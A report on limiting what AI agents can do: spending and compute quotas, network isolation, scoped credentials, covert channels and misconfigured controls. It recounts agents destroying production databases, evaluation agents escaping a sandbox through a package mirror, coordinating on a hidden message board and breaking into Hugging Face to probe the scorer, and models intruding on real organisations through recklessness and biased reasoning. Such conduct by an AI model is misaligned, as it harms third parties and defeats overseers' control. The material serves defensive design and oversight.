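A cap on one account does not limit spending on another. Google offers a budget that can cover a whole billing account, but it only sends alerts. Google's spending cap does stop spending, but each cap covers one service in one project. A firm with five projects that each use all four eligible services would need 20 separate caps, and its permitted total would be their sum. The budget also excludes any project paid for from a different billing account. When an AWS account leaves its parent organisation, its budget starts tracking only costs incurred after the departure, and AWS sends no notice of the change.

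Users can get round a quota by spreading their queries over many accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they run, lists this among the threats that such controls face. Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty already rest on commercial technology, but that this readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. In favour of external limits, Ansari also finds that controls on the platform outside a model can persist when further training strips out the controls inside it.

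The law determines whether spending must be limited for one deployment or across all of them. A deployer may have a duty that covers only its own deployment, and a cap on that deployment satisfies that duty. If a developer must show that its model will not cause harm above some level anywhere, capping each deployment may not be enough, because a thousand deployments capped at $500 a month each could together spend $500,000 a month.

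### Scale and severity

Even a cap that works perfectly may leave the most harmful single action possible. If a cap allows at most N actions, and each can do at most h harm, the total harm cannot exceed N × h. Tightening the cap lowers N but not h. A cap can rule out the most harmful action only if it is lower than the cost of that action, and some very damaging actions cost almost nothing.

Coding agents that delete live data are the best-documented example. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes a post on X in which the founder wrote that a single call to the hosting provider had removed the database and all the backups stored with it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants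 to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the provider, Railway, reproduces the command, which is one short web request containing an access token and the identifier of the storage volume to delete. At $40 a minute, nine seconds of work costs $6, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

PocketOS was lucky. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and had broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Such a delay reduces h because it turns a permanent loss into a temporary one. A compute quota could have done the same only if it had been low enough to stop the agent from working at all.

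Other owners recovered less. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), a headline taken from the agent's own report. Later that year, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television and months of editing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

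The pattern goes back to 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change anything). *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* (danilchenko) lists four such wipes in ten months, including the Replit and PocketOS cases. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes another agent that deleted 87 tables in response to a warning about the database's structure. Madden, whose company makes database software, blames the tools for allowing such commands more than the agents for issuing them.

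Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. These cases don't show how often agents delete things, because Cyera sells protection against such damage and the press picks the dramatic cases. But the argument about severity requires only one case in which an action that used little compute or money did great damage, and PocketOS is such a case.

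In a September 2026 case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another. A quota on actions could count this as one action or as 48,000. A spending quota would have registered about $69 at the rate used above, while a rate limit of 100 file deletions a minute would have saved nearly all the files. Limiting the harmful operation itself can therefore turn a severe accident into a small one if the damage comes in many pieces, but not if a single request deletes a whole database.

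Spending caps also limit the severity of harm when the harm is the lost money itself. If the supplier agent's bank will not let it pay out more than £10,000 a month, it cannot lose £1 million to the wrong supplier, in one payment or in several. The bank's limit bounds only the direct loss, so a £50 payment to a company under sanctions could still cause the firm serious legal trouble.

### Harms that need a lot of computing

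The best argument for quotas starts from harms that no single low-compute action can produce. An attacker trying to break into a well-defended network may have to search a great deal of software for a flaw, and a large fraud may need hundreds of agents working together for weeks. In such cases h grows with the computing available, and a tight enough quota limits the system to lesser harms. The chess engine described by Hyland and colleagues is a simple example, since it plays worse when it has less time to search.

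There is good evidence that current models are more capable when they use more computing at run time. Ansari lists the main methods as sampling many answers, reasoning at greater length and running several copies together. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses extra computing at run time. Such a model would fall well below the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's rules and the proposed American pause. A quota on its running time would be one of the few ways to withhold the capability.

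Jaffe and Sherburn measured how reasoning affects the amount of chip time a model needs. In TasteVal, a model designs AI experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, the same in every run, writes the code. The model has 40 hours on one H100 chip to get the best score it can. Claude Opus 5.0 needed less chip time to reach a given result when it reasoned more between experiments. In the most demanding setup, it had to keep thinking until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It was then 1.38 times as efficient as at its ordinary maximum setting, although the 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. Newer models also make better use of a long run. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its chosen solution's test score after the first 30 chip-hours in 43% of runs, against 21% for GPT-5, so a 30-hour cap would have lowered the final score in more of the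 newer model's runs.

So the reply is right about harms that depend on search, but the quota has to meet demanding conditions. TasteVal's limit counted chip time for experiments but not the model's own reasoning, so the model could compensate for scarce chips by thinking more. A quota meant to prevent a search has to cover every resource that could substitute for the scarce one. It also has to limit the right dimension of compute use. Forty chips for one hour and one chip for forty hours are the same number of chip-hours, but as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a longer run allows more rounds of learning from earlier results, while a larger cluster allows more experiments in each round.

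Monthly quotas have a further weakness: an agent that keeps its notes can resume the search when the quota resets, so twelve small searches may add up to the large one that the quota was supposed to prevent. A quota covering the life of the project avoids this, but neither kind helps if someone does the search elsewhere. Once an attacker has found a flaw using a million dollars of computing on other accounts, a tightly capped agent may need only one request to exploit it and cause severe harm. Preventing that depends on what the agent can reach and what its credentials permit.

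### How a fixed quota loosens

A developer who relies on the reply must show that the quota is too small for the harmful work. That evidence goes out of date as AI systems learn to do more with the same amount of compute. If efficiency doubles every three months, a fixed quota allows 16 times as much work after a year.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chip time 20 models and the best attempts by human experts each needed to reach the same score on one kind of work. They estimate that the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts.

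The estimate's 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so after a year a fixed quota could allow from about five to more than 130 times as much work. The fast trend has lasted less than a year and rests on eight research tasks with quick, clear scoring, which harmful projects may lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved. Both fell by a similar proportion, so they found no sign that progress is slower on messier work.

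In the same experiments, the final scores that models reached with the full 40 hours doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months, which is growth by a factor of about 1.8 a year. A regulator worried that a system will reach a known dangerous level should use the faster trend, because it measures how quickly the computing needed to reach a given level falls. A regulator who wants to know how far a system can exceed today's best result under the same quota should use the slower trend.

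Suppose a harmful project needs 1,000 chip-hours on the day of approval and the quota is 100, which gives a tenfold safety margin. If efficiency doubles every three months, the project will fit within the quota after ten months. A hundredfold margin would last 20 months. At the older rate of one doubling every 14 months, the tenfold margin would have lasted almost four years, so a review period that was reasonable for the models of 2024 may be much too long now.

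Because TasteVal tests AI research, its result is most relevant to the SAFE AI Act's proposed bounds on inputs to development. Even if a laboratory obeyed a fixed limit on experimental computing, its research could speed up every few months as better models chose better experiments. If the trend held in the laboratories' own work, the regulator would have to halve the limit every quarter to preserve its original effect, reducing a limit of 1,000 units to 62.5 after a year.

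For a finished system, the approval can take the less drastic step of tying the quota to a named model and requiring a new calculation when the deployer replaces it. The trend is toward greater efficiency across successive models, and a given model does not become more efficient just because time passes. The approval should also name the agent software, since the gain from longer reasoning came from changing how Opus 5.0 ran, without changing its weights.

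Spending caps need closer monitoring than quotas on chips or tokens, because prices also change. In early trials, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the model's usage charges about fivefold by making better use of prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse work on text it has already processed. They measured no change in performance. A dollar cap based on the original charges would then have allowed the same model to do about five times as much of the same work. A cap based on what people charge is looser still. An expert's attempt at a TasteVal task cost $9,123 on average, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the budget for one expert attempt would pay for 32 attempts by the model.

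## Isolating the network and restricting credentials

A quota cannot stop an agent from doing great damage with a single request that uses few resources. Network isolation prevents that damage by keeping the request from reaching its target, and restricted credentials prevent it by making the target reject the request.

### How isolation works

The firm runs the supplier agent on a machine whose only route to other machines passes through a firewall. The firewall's first rules allow traffic to the bank and the invoice database, and its final rule drops everything else. Engineers call this denying by default, and they call the list of permitted destinations an allowlist. The agent cannot reach a service the firm forgot about, as it could if the firm used a blocklist, which names only forbidden destinations.

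The firewall should run somewhere the agent cannot administer, such as a separate gateway, because an agent that gains control of its own machine can rewrite any rules stored there.

A simple firewall filters traffic by numerical address, and thousands of websites can share one address. To allow one site without allowing the others at the same address, the firm adds a proxy, a server that makes requests on the agent's behalf. The proxy compares the requested site's name with the allowlist. It may also check the type of request, so that the agent can read a page but not submit a form. If the request passes, the proxy fetches the page and returns it to the agent. The firewall then needs only one exception, for the proxy.

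An allowlist entry usually allows access to a whole service. If the agent may use a site where anyone can open an account and upload files, it can send data to a stranger's account, and the proxy will record only traffic to an approved site.

A proxy also has its own connection to the outside. So does a package mirror, a server that downloads and stores copies of public software so that isolated machines can install it without contacting the internet. An agent behind the mirror cannot reach the internet directly but can reach a server that does, so the isolation depends on that server performing only its intended function.

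Full disconnection removes this dependence because there is no proxy whose flaws could open a path. The machine has no route to any server with an outside connection, and people carry files in and out. The supplier agent would lose most of its usefulness, since it could only list payments for a clerk to make, but a model that summarises a fixed archive would lose very little.

### How credentials limit authority

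An agent that can reach the bank should still be allowed to do only some of what a bank customer can do. The firm gives the agent its own identity, separate from employees and other agents. To pay an invoice, the agent presents that identity to a credential service, which checks the firm's policy and issues a token. The token specifies the permitted action (a payment), the resources (one account and the suppliers already on the list) and an expiry time, perhaps fifteen minutes away. The bank checks the token on every request and refuses anything the token does not permit.

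If the token leaks into a log, whoever finds it the next day cannot use it. Because the agent has its own identity, the firm can tell which agent made a payment and cut off that agent without stopping the others. But narrow tokens do little to limit the agent if an administrator's password sits in a file on the same machine, so the firm also has to search for credentials it never meant the agent to have.

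In the PocketOS case, the request that deleted the database worked because its token had permission to delete a storage volume. The same request would have failed with a read-only token.

The firm can add an approval gate for actions that are too useful to forbid but too serious to authorize with a token alone. The agent submits the proposed action to a service outside its control, and a person approves or refuses it. The service carries out approved actions with a credential that the agent never holds, because an agent with that credential could skip the gate.

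Somebody also has to write the allowlists and token policies. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a typical AI company's internal coding agent, which they reconstructed from public documents. The documents describe the controls that enforce access rules, command allowlists and sandboxes, but not who writes the policy that each control enforces. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have such people without disclosing it. A regulator should still ask for the name of whoever writes each policy, because a firewall enforces an allowlist even if it was written carelessly.

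### Why these limits can bound severity

A quota lowers N, the number of actions an agent can take. Isolation and credentials lower h, the harm from the worst of those actions:

h = the largest harm(a, t), over every target t the agent can reach and every action a its credentials permit on t.

The supplier agent might have four such pairs: reading an invoice, marking it as paid, reading the account balance, and paying a listed supplier. The worst outcome is probably paying the wrong listed supplier, up to the bank's limit of £10,000 a month. Deleting the database is not one of the pairs, and giving the agent more computing power would not add it.

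This list of pairs is complete only while the boundary holds. An agent can use extra computing to search for flaws in the proxy or the credential service, and one flaw may add many targets at once. The overshoot of a spending cap can be calculated, but when isolation fails, the agent can reach whatever lies beyond the boundary, which nobody has listed.

### Channels that remain open

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program would not pass the data on. Even with the obvious routes blocked, the program could encode the data in its bill, which is a legitimate output. It could also vary how heavily it loads the computer, so that another program could read the pattern. Lampson called this second route a covert channel because nobody designed it to carry information. A program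 that cannot call any other program is much easier to confine, but few useful programs can work that way. If a confined program calls another, the customer has to trust the second program or confine it too.

Lampson was concerned with leaked information, but an agent can also send commands. Leaking information and sending commands both require a channel, and a working AI deployment always has at least one.

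Permitted services are the clearest example of a channel that network isolation leaves open. The supplier agent's payments include a reference field that can hold any short text. Restricting the field to an invoice number leaves less room for a message, but the agent can still signal through the order in which it pays invoices.

Shared components are harder to notice. Two agents in separate sandboxes with no direct connection can still communicate through a shared package mirror, cache or disk if one can change something there that the other can see.

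A disconnected agent can also affect the outside world through people who act on its outputs. If a clerk makes every payment on the agent's list, the agent can in effect pay anyone the clerk can. The firm therefore has to limit the clerk's permissions as well as the agent's.

### What an isolation claim must specify

Writing "the system runs in a sandbox" in a filing leaves most of this out. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a taxonomy from Fujitsu's European research arm, defines a sandbox by eight parts. The table applies them to the supplier agent.

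| Part | What the firm would specify |
|---|---|
| System under test | The model version, the agent software and its tools |
| Environment | A test copy of the bank connection and the invoice database |
| Boundary | The firewall rules, the proxy's allowlist and the scope of each token |
| Inputs the tester can vary | Invoices, including forged ones that contain instructions to the agent |
| Monitoring | A record of every request, whether allowed or refused |
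| Interventions | A way to revoke the agent's tokens at once |
| Evidence kept | Logs, configuration files and software versions |
| Residual risk | Text in payment references, and clerks who approve without reading |

The firm also has to state its assumptions about fidelity (how closely the test bank resembles the real one), coverage (which attacks the testers tried), observability (what the logs would miss), containment (how much harm could occur during the test), transfer (why the result should hold in live use), and governance (who may review the evidence).

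Evidence of containment includes a network diagram, the firewall rules, access records and the scope of credentials. Singh and colleagues give their top grade only to a boundary and a means of intervention that have been tested. Each threat also needs its own record of the attacker's goals and abilities, the attack path, the boundary it crosses, the target, the consequence, and the control meant to stop it. When the system is a capable agent, the list of attackers should include the agent.

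They grade each kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and a claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. For example, an agent may do well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with self-hosted websites and simulated tools. Even excellent records from these tests contain no evidence that permission gates would hold on real accounts, so the support for a claim that the agent is safe on real accounts is "absent", and running more test tasks would not raise that grade.

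The grades are the researchers' own judgements, and strong grades throughout would not prove a system safe. But the rule suits a law that puts the burden of proof on the developer, because it treats unclear evidence as absent. The rule would also have exposed a gap in the best-documented failure of isolation so far.

### The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. On 21 July it disclosed that agents had got out of what it called a "highly isolated environment" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said the agents could use the network there only to install software packages, which they did through Artifactory, a package mirror that the company hosted itself. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company had tested and validated the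 sandbox. It also meant to keep the agents apart from one another.

The rules worked as OpenAI intended, so this problem differed from misconfigured isolation. The agents had no direct internet access, but the package mirror did, and OpenAI relied on it to do nothing except fetch packages. OpenAI's technical report explains that many workloads also shared one credential for the mirror by design.

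The package mirror was not designed to keep its users apart either, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

The July break-in followed two months of smaller ones, which the table sets beside OpenAI's responses.

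| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in the package mirror asking others for a file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the mirror | Around this time, an internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator access to the mirror | An alert led staff to the evaluation, and they advised that it need not stop |
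| 4–7 July | Heavy use crashed the mirror | It took the mirror offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Some regained internet access through a separate, previously unknown flaw | |
| 10 July | One found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them | |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds took part in breaking into Hugging Face | |
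| 19–20 July | Some gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation; it stopped the evaluation and notified Hugging Face |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

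Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board, but isolation has to hold against every agent. If each run had a one in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape in 20,000 independent runs would be 86%. The message board then let other agents use what one agent had discovered.

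Removing the shared credential did not prevent this. The July board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, which shows how a shared component can become a channel. OpenAI's limits on its own credentials also did not restrict what the agents could do outside, because once they had internet access, they used keys that other people had left exposed. A developer's token policy covers only the tokens the developer issues, so isolation has to keep the agent away from everyone else's.

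Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's scorer did not. Even when a system has nothing to gain by leaving its isolated environment, a developer therefore cannot count on it to stay inside.

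The three independent researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the earlier escapes during training, the break-in at OpenAI's own cluster or the company's planned fixes, for which OpenAI is the main source.

OpenAI's data also suggest that a tighter quota on reasoning would probably have reduced the chance of an escape. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer an agent could reason about a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. However, a tighter quota would also have interfered with the test, which was meant to find the models' maximum ability.

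For the same reason, OpenAI had left off several protections that its customers get. It later found in experiments that ChatGPT's standard instructions and agent software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was also not running automated monitoring of the models' reasoning on these evaluations. The company says its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but this is a favourable test because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident. During the incident, the agents had been back on the internet for eleven days before an alert started the investigation that uncovered them.

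According to the technical report, OpenAI did more than repair the flaw. It removed the package mirror from the research environment and now bars high-risk workloads from *transitive* internet access, meaning access through another system that has it. Two separate layers enforce the network limits, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own boundary. The ban on transitive access follows Lampson's rule about called programs fairly closely. To meet this standard, an isolation claim would have to list every service the agent can reach and everything those services can reach.

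It is uncertain whether that will be enough for more capable models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". It also alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes, and misled the public about how secure its sandboxes were. It says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents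 more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI has since taken steps that include publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

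The two sides also differ on who discovered the escape. The California Attorney General says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of it from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's published timeline, Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without identifying the source, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to the escape after its own alert three days later.

An escape can be foreseeable even when the flaw that allows it is unknown. OpenAI did not know about the flaw that the agents used on 8 July, but agents had reached the internet through the same package mirror in May and taken control of it in June. The company then resumed testing with a rebuilt mirror that still had an outside connection. In its defence, OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and it says the leaders handling the July response did not grasp the significance of the message board. It has since conceded that some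 early signals should have led it to act sooner.

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which requires a developer to prove that a system is bounded. The unfair competition claim depends partly on what OpenAI told the public, so a developer that overstates how well it isolates a system may be liable for the statement as well as for the escape. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and a court order to end the alleged nuisance. If it wins, a judge could set containment conditions that California's AI safety statute leaves to the developer.

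## Finding misconfigured limits before they are relied on

A developer can unintentionally overstate how well it isolates a system if a control is misconfigured, meaning that its settings do not enforce what the developer believes they do. For example, a firm might install Google's sample program for disabling billing but forget to turn off simulation mode, so the program would not actually disable billing. An agent behind a misconfigured firewall can connect to the internet without exploiting a flaw, as OpenAI's agents had to.

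Misconfiguration is a problem for a bounded-operation requirement because the filing doesn't reveal it. The network diagram, the written policy and the statement that the agent has no internet access can all be prepared in good faith and still be wrong.

### How common misconfiguration is

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary cloud computing. The published figures vary widely, and none measures how likely a given limit is to be wrong, which is what a regulator would want to know.

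For the *Top Threats to Cloud Computing Survey Report 2026* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 507 professionals rated the importance of 23 issues from 1 to 10, according to Campus Technology's *CSA's Top Cloud Threats* (2026). "Misconfiguration and inadequate change control" came fifth, with 7.77, after coming first in 2024. The ranking reflects professionals' concerns and does not measure how often problems occur. The scores are also very close, with the top issue at 7.95 and the eleventh at 7.45. The top issue, identity and access management, includes excessive permissions and misconfigured trust relationships, so some misconfigurations are also covered by the top issue.

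Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, reported by almost a hundred contributors such as insurers, police forces and forensic firms. Employees' errors caused 1,750 of them, or about 8%. Misconfiguration was one of the three most common errors, along with losing data and sending it to the wrong person, so misconfiguration can account for at most 8% of breaches.

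Verizon's definitions are narrow, though. A misconfiguration means putting a data store on the internet without suitable access controls, and a breach means that an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. These definitions exclude a firewall that let an agent out without any data leaking, and an exposed database that nobody is known to have read. Security researchers find most of these databases, but Verizon does not know how often someone less scrupulous found them first.

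The share of breaches caused by errors fell from 25% in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Verizon found that errors caused slightly more breaches than in the previous year, so the share seems to have fallen because other kinds of breach grew faster, and probably not because people make fewer mistakes.

In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), the share of intrusions that began with a misconfiguration varies widely with the sample. In the second half of 2025, it was 21% in a subset of incidents on Google's own cloud, down from 29.4% in the first half of the year. It was 7% in the cases that Google's security business Mandiant handled across all major cloud services. Attacks on people's identities, such as phone calls that trick a help desk into resetting a password, dominate the Mandiant cases.

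Government sources give little indication of how often misconfiguration leads to security incidents. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*. ENISA (2025) divides entry routes into five categories, led by phishing at about 60%. The categories add up to 100% and don't include misconfiguration, so an intrusion that began with an open firewall rule must have been counted under another category or left out. In the United States, CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency, cited recent incidents as evidence of "significant risks" from misconfiguration when it ordered civilian agencies to secure their cloud services, but its announcement gave no count.

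The most quoted figure is a forecast by the research firm Gartner that customers would be at fault in 99% of cloud security failures through 2025. Panetta (2019), in *Is the Cloud Secure?*, gave it with no sample or method. The forecast was already in circulation by then, and its wording has stayed much the same while its end date has changed, so it is closer to a standing opinion than to a finding. TechRadar's *The public cloud is not safe* quotes a version that put the figure at 95% by 2020, and Gartner (2018) predicted at least 95% through 2022. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight*, a page promoting tools that look for misconfigurations, quotes 99% through 2023.

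"The customer's fault" also covers much more than misconfiguration, including weak passwords and poor management. Even if the 99% figure were right, it would only measure customers' share of the blame for failures that have already happened. A regulator could fairly conclude that a cloud provider's good record is little evidence that a customer's own firewall rules are correct, but not that most customers' rules are wrong.

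### What a small error rate adds up to

Since nobody publishes an error rate per setting, a developer has to assume one or measure its own. Suppose the supplier agent's limits depend on 40 independent settings, such as firewall rules, token permissions and quotas, and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%, so there is about an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. Getting that below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 4,000 per setting.

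If an error makes a limit tighter than intended, it doesn't weaken the showing that the agent's operation is bounded, and the agent soon fails to do its job and somebody complains. Nobody complains about a limit that is too loose, so that error can stay in place for a long time.

The assumption of independence also matters. If 1,000 deployments each had their own 40 independent settings, about 180 would contain an error. If the firm copied one template to all 1,000, there would be an 18% chance that every deployment had the same fault. Copying makes errors easier to find and fix, but one mistake can undo the limits in every deployment.

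### Capital One in 2019

The Capital One breach shows how an over-broad permission can turn one mistake into a large loss. In March 2019 an intruder copied data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from the bank's storage on Amazon's cloud. Most of the data came from credit card applications, and it included about 140,000 American Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian social insurance numbers.

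The intruder got in through a misconfigured firewall in front of one of the bank's web applications and obtained the temporary credentials that the firewall used. Those credentials allowed the intruder to list and read the bank's stored files, and the FBI's complaint describes more than 700 storage folders. The firewall needed to inspect traffic, but it probably had no need to read stored credit card applications.

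The first error let someone in, and the second determined how much they could take. With narrower credentials, the same break-in might have exposed only a few log files. The bank could have found the second error with a short test that used the firewall's credentials to request a customer's file and checked whether the storage service refused.

Capital One learned of the theft on 17 July, almost four months later, when an outsider who had seen signs of it online emailed the bank. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large American banks, fined it $80 million. The regulator faulted the bank for moving major systems to the cloud without first assessing the risks effectively, and found that the bank's internal auditors had missed many weaknesses in the cloud controls. The bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle customers' claims. A court convicted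 the intruder, a former Amazon employee, in 2022.

### Anthropic's evaluations in 2026

In 2026 a similar mistake let AI models break into real organisations. Anthropic was testing its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. An outside partner, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic's instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it.

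Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own escape. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation, affecting three organisations in total. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second such disclosure by a major AI laboratory in a month.

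A fourth incident came to light in August. AI agents had carried out the first search and missed a batch of transcripts that included a run from January. Anthropic found the batch while collecting material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic described all four incidents in an assessment published in early September.

| Model | Runs | What it did outside the exercise | How it treated the targets |
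|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems | Took them for part of the exercise, after trying to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a company's live database | Recognised the company as real but assumed that it was a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
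| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that the internet was a replica, then realised that it was real and stopped |

In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, the connection was open and a model went on to break into something. Anthropic gives no figure for runs in which the connection was open and the model left it alone, so these figures don't show how often the limit was missing.

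The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The January run went unnoticed for at least six months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had detected the activity. Each run involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but a test before the first run might have revealed the internet access in seconds.

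A simple test might not have caught every fault. Opus 4.7's environment had a direct internet connection, so trying to load any public web page would have exposed the fault. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise, and a tester who used only the credentials issued to the model could have missed that route.

### Why the model was a poor backup

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model's own goals and restraint. The models had been told they were offline and appeared to believe it. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote, and it identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and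 recklessness in pursuit of the task.

The best evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before.

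When the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

The research model may have stopped only by luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the run from around that point. In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns against reading much into those rates, because its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly identified the environment as fake.

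Developers who rely on external limits can be fairly confident that an instruction in the prompt is not an external limit, and that they can't count on a sensible model to notice when the real limit is missing. These prompts described the network settings falsely and contained no instruction. Anthropic now wants test prompts to say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The new wording remains a valid instruction when the settings are wrong.

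### Testing that forbidden actions fail

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks partners who test its less-restricted models to verify that configuration before every evaluation. A developer preparing evidence of legal compliance can do the same, starting with a list of what the deployment must be unable to do. The table applies this to the supplier agent.

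| Limit | Must fail | Must still work | Live setting to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Connecting to an outside test server, by name and by numerical address | Reaching the bank and the invoice database | Firewall rules and the proxy's allowlist |
| Restricted credentials | Adding a supplier; deleting a dummy invoice | Paying a listed supplier one penny | Permissions attached to the current token |
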